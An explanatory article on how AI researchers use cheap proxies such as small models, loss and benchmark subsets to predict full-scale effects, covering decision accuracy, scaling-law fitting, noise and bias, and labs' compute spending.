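# Cheap proxies in AI research: how well small, inexpensive tests predict the real effect of an improvement

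## What is a cheap proxy, and why does AI research depend on them?

In artificial intelligence research, a cheap proxy is an inexpensive measurement that researchers use in place of an expensive one to decide whether a change to an AI system is an improvement. The system is usually a large language model, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. Suppose a developer wants to know whether adding mathematical text to the training data would make such a model better at reasoning. The developer could train the full-sized model twice, once with the extra text and once without, and compare the results. For the largest models, that could cost hundreds of millions of dollars extra to settle one question out of many. So developers compare two small models instead, or they measure something that is quicker to test than reasoning ability. They then have to assume that the result holds for the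 large model, or pay to check it at full size later.

### Training and measuring a model

A language model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and what comes out is a probability for every token that might follow. Training runs through a body of text and adjusts the parameters, step by step, so that the tokens that really did come next get a higher probability. Each token costs about six arithmetic operations per parameter: two to compute the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. That gives the standard rule of thumb:

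training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP.

The usual score during training is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over all the tokens in a text. Lower is better. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives the correct token a probability of one eighth every time, its loss is ln 8, about 2.08, and its perplexity is 8, so it does as well as someone who guesses among eight equally likely tokens. Researchers normally compute both on text they kept out of training, and they call the loss on that text validation loss.

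Benchmarks test the abilities people want from a model, which rarely include guessing the next token. Each benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as school science questions or programming problems, with a scoring rule.

Hyperparameters are settings that the researcher chooses and training does not change, such as the learning rate (how much each training step adjusts the model) or the batch size (how much text each step uses). In an ablation, the researcher removes or changes one component, keeps everything else the same, trains again and compares the results.

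Work on a model falls into four areas. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns from huge quantities of text. Post-training then shapes the model for use, either with examples of good answers or with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Elicitation tries to get better results from the finished model without changing its parameters. It uses better prompts, extra computation at the time of use, or a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to work in steps. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs, and research on it mostly aims to do this faster or at lower cost.

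### Three ways to make an experiment cheaper

The target is the expensive result that a researcher cares about, such as the capability of the full-scale model, and the proxy is whatever cheaper measurement takes its place. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, write the target down exactly, in the notation that statisticians use for the effects of interventions:

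τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here ψ is the training recipe, meaning everything about a run that the developer controls, such as architecture, data and hyperparameters. The change under test, called the treatment, is *a*, and ∅ means leaving the recipe as it was. The outcome, *y*, might be a benchmark score. E is an average, used because two runs can differ slightly by chance. The effect τ is the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it.

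To estimate those averages properly, a developer would need many full-scale runs of each kind, but König and colleagues point out that developers can train only once at the largest scale. A researcher therefore has to replace at least one of three parts of the formula: the recipe, the treatment or the outcome.

A cook who wants to try a new spice in the soup for a wedding has much the same options. She can make a small pot, stir the spice into a finished pot instead of cooking it in from the start, or taste a spoonful herself instead of waiting to hear what two hundred guests think.

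The small pot corresponds to a smaller model, or proxy model. In König and colleagues' example, the researcher tests the extra mathematical data on a model with 1 billion parameters, when the model of interest has 90 billion. The small model follows the same recipe, scaled down using rules for adjusting the learning rate and other hyperparameters to model size. Alternatively, the researcher can keep the parameter count the same and train on fewer tokens. Both methods measure the effect the researcher cares about, but on a different model from the one of interest, and the effect may change with scale.

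A cheap proxy can keep the real model but replace the intervention with a cheaper one. For example, researchers can fine-tune a finished model on mathematical data (a short bout of further training), which takes far less compute than pretraining the model again with that data. König and colleagues give an example of how this can mislead. Researchers who want to know whether a model leaks private text from its training data often fine-tune it on that text, repeating the text several times. In pretraining, a model typically sees a document once, and what it saw early on tends to fade. The fine-tuning experiments therefore overestimate the leakage, and a developer who relied on them might sacrifice performance for privacy that the model already had.

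Tasting a spoonful corresponds to using an outcome that is cheaper to measure, such as validation loss instead of task performance, or the score on a small part of a benchmark instead of the whole. Researchers who do this can test the right model and the right change but still not measure the outcome they care about.

Many experiments make more than one substitution. A small pretraining run judged by its loss replaces both the model and the outcome. In elicitation and inference, by contrast, the finished model already exists, so researchers can often test it directly and reduce only how much they measure, such as by running fifty tasks instead of a thousand or timing one component instead of the whole system. Researchers can measure how well any of these substitutes works, for instance by counting how often the proxy picks the option that also wins at full scale. König and colleagues sort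 the ways proxies can fail into four types of validity.

### What the saving comes to

Developers usually train larger models on more text. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, both factors in the formula for training compute grow together, so compute rises with the square of model size. A model a tenth as large then takes a hundredth of the compute to train.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) compare the compute needed to train models between 4 million and 1 billion parameters. The table applies the compute formula to these sizes with 32 tokens per parameter, the ratio they used to train their own small models. The compute ratios are round because the sizes are powers of two.

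| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Runs for the price of one 1B run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 34 billion | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
| 134 million | 4.3 billion | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 64 |
| 34 million | 1.1 billion | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1,024 |
| 4 million | 134 million | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 65,536 |

By the same reasoning, training one 90-billion-parameter model would take as much compute as training 8,100 models with 1 billion parameters each.

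Lourie and colleagues used the saving to revisit where in the network to put the layers that keep its internal numbers in a reasonable range, a design question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. They trained 1,535 models with 4, 34 or 134 million parameters, randomly varying at least six hyperparameters between runs. At the rates in the table, all these runs together cost about as much as four or five runs at 1 billion parameters. The 256 largest models accounted for nearly all of that cost, while the 639 smallest together cost about a hundredth as much as a single run at 1 billion parameters.

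Some of the compute saved by using small models goes into tuning them, because they are sensitive to their hyperparameters. Lourie and colleagues found that it may take trying hundreds of settings at a given size to get meaningful results. They still think the tradeoff is worthwhile, since a 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip used for most AI training.

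A proxy costs far less money than its target. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into dollars by dividing by the speed a chip achieves in practice and multiplying by its hourly rent. They assume that pretraining gets 15 to 35 percent of a chip's peak speed and that the chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Under those assumptions, the billion-parameter run in the table costs between $270 and $1,200.

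At the other end of the scale is GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in early 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's use of computing power, estimated that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at the same $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Multiplying the three low figures gives about $130 million, and multiplying the three high ones gives about $1.2 billion. The true cost is probably well inside that range, but even the low end is more than a hundred thousand times the cost of the billion-parameter run.

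### How developers divide their compute

The final training run, which produces the model the public uses, appears to be a small part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on inference. Final training runs for released models took only about $500 million of the $5 billion. Developers prepare for a final run with what the industry calls derisking runs, which are small or partial training runs that test whether a change is safe and useful to include in the large one.

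The evidence for this estimate is weak. It comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of that year are projections. The reports put research compute at $1 billion, "amortized" over several years. Epoch took this to mean two years, which implies $2 billion of actual spending. Epoch combines training and research because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them.

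Since then two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, have gone public in Hong Kong and disclosed what they spend on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu matched those disclosures with estimates of what the companies' published models cost to train.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share that went to final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to autumn 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
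| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The error bars are wide. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a single video model, Hailuo 02, whose training might have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 percent. The figures also measure spending rather than computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, between runs or while someone hunts for a bug, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending. Even so, final runs seem unlikely to make up the majority of either, at least for these three companies.

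No one has published a breakdown of the other 77 to 90 percent. Lourie and colleagues cite Denain and Wu, among others, for the claim that experiments dominate the cost of developing a model. That claim goes slightly beyond the data, because the remainder also covers synthetic training data, basic research, and models that the company trained but never released. Not every experiment is cheap, either. Still, a company that spends nine times as much on everything else as on its final runs probably spends a good part of that money finding out what to train.

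Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, said in a podcast interview that a lab wants to be sure it has the algorithm right before it commits to a long and costly pretraining run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites the interview.

If that is what the money pays for, a company that can learn from its rivals which ideas worked should be able to skip some of that spending and put more of its compute into final runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in three companies. MiniMax fits it, but Z.ai does not, and they draw no conclusion from such a small sample.

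The sums have grown since 2024. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2025. It also thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, although its final run used less. Drawing on the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion went to serving customers. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The published figures do not separate experiments from final runs, so they cannot be used to check the pattern in the table.

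The value of these experiments depends on which areas of AI research have cheap proxies, and on how far developers can trust that the change that performs best on a proxy will also perform best at full scale.

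## How is the reliability of a proxy measured?

A developer who tries a change on a proxy might want to know whether the change helps at all, whether it beats the other changes under consideration, or how much it will help at full scale. To answer the first question, the proxy has to get the sign of the effect right; for the second, the ranking of the options; and for the third, the size of the effect. A proxy can get one of these right and another wrong, so researchers measure each in its own way. Every measure requires some cases where researchers have also tested the change on the target, so that they can compare the proxy's results with the target's.

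### Sign, ranking and size

When a developer compares a single change with an existing model, the simplest measure of a proxy's reliability is the share of changes that help on the proxy but hurt at full scale, or the reverse. Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Scaling*, tested this measure, which they call the sign-reversal rate, at Meta on models that predict what users will click on. They recommend rejecting a way of shrinking the model if its rate exceeds 15 to 20 percent.

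Often there are many candidates, and the developer wants the best of them. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, who used small models to choose among 25 bodies of training text, compared every possible pair. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which the proxy picks the option that is better at the target scale:

decision accuracy = (1/|P|) × Σ 1[sign(ŷ(A) − ŷ(B)) = sign(y(A) − y(B))]

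P is the set of all pairs, y(A) and y(B) are the scores of options A and B at the target scale, and ŷ denotes the corresponding proxy scores. The bracket counts as 1 if the two signs match and 0 if they don't. Random guessing is right 50 percent of the time. Since 25 options form 300 pairs, a decision accuracy of 80 percent means 240 correct choices and 60 wrong ones. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) still uses this measure, applying it to models with 4 million parameters, which need about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute.

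Rank correlation expresses agreement between two rankings as a number from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so without ties it equals twice the decision accuracy minus one. Spearman's ρ looks at how far each option has moved. If *d* is the difference between an option's two positions and *n* is the number of options, then without ties

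ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Because the differences are squared, one option that lands far from its proper place costs more than several that land one place off.

Spearman and Kendall correlations can both be high by chance when few settings are compared. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.90 and a Kendall correlation of 0.80 between a model with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, but it compared only five hyperparameter settings. Swapping two neighbours in an otherwise identical ranking of five gives these values. Five of the 120 possible orderings do at least that well, so a random ranking would match this result about 4 percent of the time.

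When a proxy is used to predict the size of an effect, researchers measure its prediction error, usually as relative error, which is the gap between the predicted and actual scores divided by the actual score. They commonly judge scaling laws (fitted formulas that predict a large model's results from smaller ones) this way. But a small error doesn't guarantee a good decision. Suppose two datasets would give the large model scores of 60.0 and 60.5. Forecasts of 60.4 and 60.1 are both within 1 percent of the actual scores, but a developer who relied on them would choose the wrong dataset. Forecasts of 50.0 and 50.5 are off by about 17 percent but would lead to the right choice, because both are 10 points too low and the errors cancel when the developer subtracts one score from the other.

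Real benchmarks show a similar pattern. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used scaling laws to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. On SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, the prediction was off by only 0.4 percent, but ranking the 25 bodies of text by small models' SocialIQA scores gave a decision accuracy of just 55 percent. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the prediction was off by 5.3 percent, yet decision accuracy was 93 percent. The comparison is loose because the two measures come from different experiments with different target models. Still, the results fit the arithmetic, in which decision accuracy depends on how large the errors are relative to the differences between the options.

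One remedy is to predict the gap between the changed model and the existing one directly, as Wesanekar and colleagues do. They compare their average error with the noise floor, which is how much the existing model's result varies when they retrain it. For one model, they tested 14 changes they had not used to build the forecasting method. The plain proxy result was off by 0.87 times the noise floor on average, with a Spearman correlation of 0.76. Six of the 14 had effects larger than the noise floor, and the proxy ranked those six in the correct order.

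For a much larger model, the plain proxy's error on clicks was about twice the noise floor, and the researchers had to extrapolate the learning curve to bring it back below the floor. That test covered only seven changes. These proxies also used a fairly large share of the compute of a full run, 12 to 21 percent.

### Picking the best of 25

A decision accuracy of 80 percent sounds mediocre, but a worked example suggests it is quite useful. It corresponds to a Kendall correlation of 0.6. If the proxy scores and the true qualities follow a joint normal distribution, a standard formula converts this to an ordinary linear correlation:

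r = sin(π × 0.6 / 2) ≈ 0.81

Suppose a developer tests 25 options and picks the one with the best proxy score. With a perfect measure, the winner would be on average 1.97 standard deviations better than the typical option, which is the expected maximum of 25 draws from a normal distribution. With the proxy, the expected gain is 0.81 × 1.97, or about 1.6 standard deviations. The proxy ranks one pair in five wrongly, but the developer still gets about four-fifths of the available gain because most of those pairs are close, so choosing the worse option loses little.

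Regret is the performance lost by making the wrong choice. In this example it averages about 0.4 standard deviations. Regret is often closer to what a developer cares about than decision accuracy, which counts a serious mistake the same as a wrong choice between two nearly equal options. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of regret for teams that take several finalists to full scale.

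The winner's proxy score still overstates its true quality. Suppose each proxy score is the true quality plus an independent random error. A correlation of 0.81 then means that the scores spread about 1.24 times as widely as the true qualities. The winner appears to be 1.97 × 1.24 ≈ 2.4 standard deviations of true quality above average, but it is really about 1.6 above. If one such standard deviation is worth 2 benchmark points, the developer measures a gain of 4.9 points and gets 3.2.

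This is the winner's curse. An option scores highest partly because it is good and partly because it was lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next run. The developer can correct for this by multiplying the measured lead by r², about 0.65 here, or by testing the winner again and using only the new score. The correction matters most when someone adds up the gains from many such comparisons, since every gain is inflated.

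### Noise and bias

In this example, all of the proxy's error is random noise, so averaging over more runs would reduce it. Averaging four runs per option cuts the noise variance to a quarter, which raises the correlation to 0.94, the decision accuracy to 89 percent, and the expected gain to 1.85 standard deviations.

But suppose half of the original error variance is bias, because certain options consistently do better in small models for reasons that don't apply to large ones. Repeating the runs wouldn't remove this bias, so decision accuracy would never get above 85 percent, even with unlimited runs.

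Noise comes from a model's random initial parameters, the order of the training text, and when training stops. Magnusson and colleagues trained billion-parameter models three times on each body of text and found standard deviations of up to 2 percentage points of benchmark accuracy. Measuring noise this way requires training each model several times. Heineman and colleagues found that a single run is enough for a rough estimate, using the copies of a model, called checkpoints, that developers save during training. On benchmarks where the scores of the last few checkpoints of one run varied a lot, scores also tended to vary a lot between separate runs.

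A proxy can be noisier and still rank options correctly if their scores are further apart. Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's signal as the difference between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models, divided by the average score. Its noise is the standard deviation of scores over the final checkpoints, also divided by the average. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well, but their ratio explained 63 percent of its variation between benchmarks. Averaging scores over several checkpoints raised decision accuracy slightly, from 68.9 to 71.3 percent for the combined score on 30 benchmarks.

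Bias is harder to notice because a biased proxy can consistently give the same wrong result. In the reinforcement learning comparison of five settings, high learning rates sometimes looked promising on the small model but seemed to make the large one overfit, or learn its training examples too closely. Wang and colleagues found a related problem when they used small models to rank training data. At standard learning rates, the Spearman correlation with the large models' ranking was below 0.75, while much smaller learning rates raised it above 0.92. Such a large gain from changing one setting suggests that much of the original error was bias, which repeating the standard runs wouldn't have removed.

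### Four types of validity

The four types of validity that König and colleagues use come from the social sciences.

Statistical validity means that the estimate from a limited number of runs is close to what unlimited runs would give. Random noise can reduce it. Internal validity means that the change caused the measured difference. It is at risk when researchers compare other people's published models instead of running an experiment. Newer models often combine a new architecture with training data better suited to the benchmarks, so a gain from the data can be mistaken for a gain from the architecture.

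External validity means that the effect carries over to the training recipe the researcher cares about. Construct validity means that the experiment tests the intended change and outcome. Failures of internal, external or construct validity are all forms of bias, so repeating the experiment doesn't fix them.

Proxy experiments usually have strong statistical and internal validity, because small runs are cheap enough to repeat and the researcher controls what differs between them. The risk of a misleading result depends on which part of the experiment the researcher has replaced. In the table, τ is the effect of a change *a* on an outcome *y* under a recipe ψ, as in the formula for the target, and a prime marks the cheap substitute.

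| What the proxy replaces | Example | What has to hold | Validity at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 1 billion parameters instead of 90 billion | τ(a, y; ψ′) = τ(a, y; ψ) | External |
| The change | Fine-tuning instead of pretraining on new data | τ(a′, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ) | Construct |
| The outcome | Part of a benchmark instead of all of it | τ(a, y′; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ) | Construct |

These equations hold only if the proxy gets the size of the effect right, which is more than most decisions need. A developer choosing between two options only needs the sign of the difference. When the outcome is loss instead of a benchmark score, the two sides of each equation are in different units, so at best there is a stable conversion between them.

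Judging a small run by its loss threatens both external and construct validity. A proxy that uses the full-sized model can also be unreliable. König and colleagues cite evidence that estimates from part of a benchmark are inaccurate for the best-performing models, which frontier developers most need to compare.

### Checking a proxy against past results

Researchers cannot tell from small runs alone whether the results hold at large scale. Medicine has the same problem. Doctors treating AIDS can count a patient's CD4 white blood cells long before they know whether a drug prevents deaths, and medical statisticians call a stand-in like this count a surrogate endpoint. Prentice's criterion, a strict test of a surrogate, requires that the treatment make no further difference to the outcome among patients with the same surrogate value. CD4 count would fail this test for a drug that raised it but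 also damaged the heart, because patients who took the drug would do worse than untreated patients with the same count.

In AI, the test is whether models with the same loss are equally capable with and without the change. Lourie and colleagues ran a test like this on two placements of the normalisation layers. They plotted accuracy on several benchmarks against loss, and models with either placement fell on the same curve. This supports using loss as a proxy when choosing between the two placements. The researchers don't expect loss to work as a proxy when comparing models trained on different data.

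Online businesses rely more on a proxy's track record. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a product to different groups of users, but it may have to wait a long time to learn which version keeps people coming back. In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, Tripuraneni and colleagues (2023) use a company's log of past tests, which contains both the quick measurements and the long-term results, to find the weighted combination of quick measurements that will work best as a proxy in future tests.

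Wesanekar and colleagues do much the same with AI models. They keep a collection of changes whose full-scale effects they already know, try different ways of shrinking the model on it, and adopt the one that best predicts the known effects. They judge each method on changes held back from the fitting, so that it can't score well merely by fitting the old cases. A good record on past changes is still weak evidence about a new kind of change, and the researchers also recommend some full-scale checks for unfamiliar architectures.

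### Many cheap runs or a few expensive ones

A developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between testing more options, repeating tests and running larger tests. In the example with a correlation of 0.81, using 100 small runs to test 25 options four times each would give an expected gain of 1.85 standard deviations, while testing 100 options once each would give 2.03. If the developer has 100 ideas of equal average quality, testing more of them is the better use of the money, although the winner's score will be more inflated.

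Successive halving starts with many options and spends more only on the ones that do well. Suppose there are 16 options and a full training run costs 16 units:

1. Train all 16 options for 1 unit each and drop the worse half.
2. Continue the remaining 8 until each has had 2 units, and drop the worse half again.
3. Continue the remaining 4 to 4 units each, and keep the best 2.
4. Continue those to 8 units each, keep the better one and train it to the full 16.

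The total is 48 units, compared with 256 for training every option fully. Noise does limited harm in the early rounds, because the best option only has to finish in the top half. Bias is more dangerous, because a change whose benefit appears late in training may be eliminated in the first round.

Methods such as Hyperband seem to suit a wider range of choices than Wesanekar and colleagues allow. They argue that these methods suit choices within a fixed architecture but not changes to architecture or data, because each such change needs its own training run. However, Heineman and colleagues compared models partway through training on different data, and smoothing the scores over time made the early ranking agree better with the final one at almost every stage of training.

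The budget problem is different when researchers fit a scaling law and extrapolate it. Lourie and colleagues work out how many runs to do at each model size in this case. A simple scaling law is a straight line on logarithmic scales, and a prediction from a fitted line is a weighted sum of the measurements. With four equally spaced sizes and a target one step beyond the largest, the weights are −½, 0, ½ and 1, from smallest to largest. The prediction therefore includes the full error at the largest size and none of the error at the second smallest.

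A researcher who tries *M* random hyperparameter settings will probably miss the best one, so the measured loss is slightly too high. This expected error shrinks roughly in proportion to *M*^(−2/γ), where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning the number of independent directions in which a bad setting raises the loss. If 100 runs are enough when γ is 2, about 14 give the same accuracy when γ is 1, and about 860 are needed when γ is 3. Large models tend to have a lower γ, so they need fewer runs.

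The best division of the budget minimises the sum of these shortfalls, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. At that point, one more unit of compute would reduce the total error by the same amount at any size that gets a share. The table applies the formula to a budget with enough compute for about 800 of the smallest runs. It assumes that a run at each size uses four times as much compute as a run at the size below, that γ is 2 for the two smaller sizes and 1 for the two larger ones, and that the losses have the same spread at every size.

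| Model size | Cost of one run | Weight in the prediction | Number of runs | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1 | −½ | about 71 | 9% |
| Second | 4 | 0 | 1 | under 1% |
| Third | 16 | ½ | about 11 | 22% |
| Largest | 64 | 1 | 8 or 9 | 69% |

Most of the runs use the smallest size, though the largest size takes up most of the compute. The second size has a single run to constrain the fit.

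Lourie and colleagues have not yet tried this plan. Its derivation ignores random differences between runs and treats the scaling law as a straight line, which is exact only if the researcher already knows the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of scale removes. The weights also grow as the target moves further from the measured sizes. For a target two steps beyond the largest size, they become −0.8, −0.1, 0.6 and 1.3, so an error at the largest size is multiplied by 1.3 in the prediction. When the researchers fitted scaling laws to separate samples of small runs, the curves agreed well near the data but diverged at larger scales.

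## Can small training runs predict the loss of a large one?

Small runs predict a large model's loss more reliably than they predict most of its other properties, because loss falls smoothly as models grow and train on more text. Developers use these predictions to choose a model's size and the amount of training text, or to compare training recipes. The accuracy of a prediction depends mostly on how well developers tuned the small runs and how far they extrapolate from them.

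### Fitting a scaling law

The most widely used scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022 in their work on a model called Chinchilla, gives the loss of a model with *p* parameters trained on *d* tokens:

L(p, d) = ε + A/p^α + B/d^β

Here ε is the irreducible loss, which exists because several words could often come next in a text and no model can always predict which one the writer chose. A/p^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/d^β is the extra loss due to its limited training text. If α is 0.35, doubling the number of parameters shrinks the size term by about a fifth.

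A researcher who wants a forecast goes through these steps:

1. Train small models of several sizes on several amounts of text, with the same architecture and the same kind of text throughout.
2. At each combination, try many hyperparameter settings and keep the lowest validation loss.
3. Find the values of ε, A, B, α and β that minimise the sum of the squared differences between the formula and the measured losses.
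4. Check the result on somewhat larger models that played no part in the fit.
5. Put the planned model's *p* and *d* into the formula.

With five unknowns, step 3 needs a computer, but a simpler case works by hand. Suppose the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and α equals β. The two shrinking terms then merge into one, and the loss is ε + K/p^α. Suppose three small models, each four times the size of the one before, give these losses:

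| Parameters | Loss | Drop from the previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4.00 | |
| 40 million | 3.40 | 0.60 |
| 160 million | 3.04 | 0.36 |

The second drop is 0.6 times the first. If the pattern continues, the next drops will be 0.216, 0.130, 0.078 and so on, and all remaining drops will add up to 0.216 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.54. The irreducible loss is therefore 3.04 − 0.54 = 2.50, and α is ln(1/0.6) / ln 4, or about 0.37. After three more steps, the model would have about 10 billion parameters and a predicted loss of 2.62. Training it would take about 4,000 times as much compute as training the largest of the three original models.

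Without ε, the law is a straight line on logarithmic scales, which is easier to fit. But the best line through these three points predicts a loss of 2.00 at 10 billion parameters, well below the irreducible loss. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) shows the same mistake on Pythia, a family of openly published models. Without an irreducible loss, the fitted law predicted a loss 0.50 too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. Including the term cut the average error on the larger models from 22 to 6 percent for standard Pythia, and from 22 to 10 percent for a version trained on text without duplicates.

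Even with ε, the formula only describes the normal range of training. It gives an infinite loss for a model that has seen no text, but an untrained model's loss is finite. It also always predicts a lower loss for a larger model, although a very large model trained on very little text can overfit.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

In one early case, according to König and colleagues, the Chinese developer DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of its 67-billion-parameter model using models trained with a thousandth of the compute.

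A more recent forecast is stronger evidence because the researchers committed to it in advance, so they could not choose the fitting method after seeing the result. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation for one of a series of open models called Delphi, reports that the team pre-registered a prediction for the largest model in the series, which has 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. The final loss was within 0.2 percent of the prediction, which used 300 times less compute than the run. However, this is the team's own account of a single forecast, which could have been accurate by luck.

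Retrospective tests have given mixed results. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* used 221 of the Chinchilla training runs, with models of up to 4 billion parameters, to predict the loss of larger ones. A power law was off by 1.34 percent on average, and a more flexible curve by 0.79 percent. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and tested it on models with 60 to 600 million. The typical error was about 8 percent, compared with 5 percent on the runs used for the fit. The paper describes this as clean transfer, but an error of that size could easily be larger than the difference in loss between two reasonable recipes.

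The broadest survey, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024), collected results for 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to them. The best error was typically 4 percent, compared with an average of 18 percent from assuming that the large model would do no better than the small ones.

Some of their forecasts were much worse. In one experiment, they borrowed the size term from a law fitted to other models so that they needed less data from the family being studied. With this method, they predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to within 1 percent from a 1-billion-parameter model. For OPT, a family whose largest model has 175 billion parameters, the error was 37 percent when they extrapolated from 8.7 billion parameters and 15 percent from 30 billion.

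Choshen and colleagues also report that changing only a model's random initial parameters can change its loss by up to 4 percent. They argue that a forecast with an error of up to 20 percent can still be useful, because published changes to training methods altered the loss by 4 to 50 percent. An error of 20 percent seems too large for a frontier developer, because the largest effects in their survey came from changes such as training for 30 times as long, which developers already know will help.

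In a well-controlled series, loss probably tends to vary by less than 4 percent between runs. If every large model's loss varied that much, Marin's forecast could only have come so close by luck. Marin designed one recipe for every size in advance, while Choshen and colleagues had to work with models that other people had trained for other purposes.

### Why two influential laws disagreed

A scaling law can also guide how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. Since compute is about 6pd, a larger model leaves fewer tokens for the same money. Minimising the loss under that constraint gives

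p ∝ c^(β/(α+β)) and d ∝ c^(α/(α+β))

where *c* is training compute. If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, so parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate.

Kaplan and colleagues, who published the first influential scaling laws for language models in 2020, estimated that the best model size grows with compute raised to the power 0.88. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at about 0.5. With 100 times more compute, a developer following Kaplan's exponent would train a model 58 times as large on only 1.7 times as much text, while one following Hoffmann's would increase both tenfold. Kaplan and colleagues also gave an adjusted exponent of 0.73, which still favours much larger models.

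Developers used Kaplan's law to choose the size of GPT-3 and several later models. According to Hoffmann's law, these models had too many parameters for the amount of text they trained on. Hoffmann's team used their own law to build Chinchilla, which did better than larger models trained with similar amounts of compute.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) traced the difference to details of method. The researchers trained models with 5 to 901 million parameters, starting from a close copy of Kaplan's procedure and changing one thing at a time. The table shows their results on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text.

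| Method | Exponent for model size | Best tokens per parameter at different budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's procedure | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Also count the output layer's compute | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, without decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The output layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every possible token. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their compute estimates. This made little difference for large models, but the estimates for the smallest models missed about 90 percent of the compute.

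Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises to its full value. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Small models used up their compute budget before or soon after the warmup finished, so they seemed to need more text than they did. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the model's number of parameters.

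The batch size was also too large for small models, so they trained for only a few hundred steps. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected a different cause, the way the learning rate decays towards the end of training. Correcting the decay changed the exponent only slightly, and the final version matched Hoffmann's result without any decay.

All three of the main problems affected small models more than large ones. An error of the same proportion at every size would only shift the fitted line up or down, but one that shrinks as models grow changes the line's slope, and therefore the exponent, so predictions get worse the further the line is extrapolated. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found results consistent with this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, where they deliberately altered the parameter counts in Hoffmann's analysis. The main results survived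 sizable changes but were most sensitive to additive or systematic errors, such as adding a fixed number of parameters to every model, which distorts the small ones most.

### Small models need much more tuning

Disputes like this one gave small models a bad reputation. Lourie and colleagues cite a survey that found scaling laws unreliable when fitted to models with 100 million parameters or fewer. They suspected that the small models in those studies were simply badly tuned.

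They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, used models with 67 and 134 million to refine the method, and kept models with 268 million for the final test. At each of the four smallest sizes, they trained more than 800 models with randomly chosen hyperparameters and recorded the loss at eight points during each run. They measured loss in bits per character, which makes results comparable between models that split text into tokens differently.

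They then repeated the fit using only some of the settings they had tried:

| Settings tried per model size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | Too much noise for a reliable fit |
| 64 | A visible law that extrapolates poorly |
| 256 | An accurate law |

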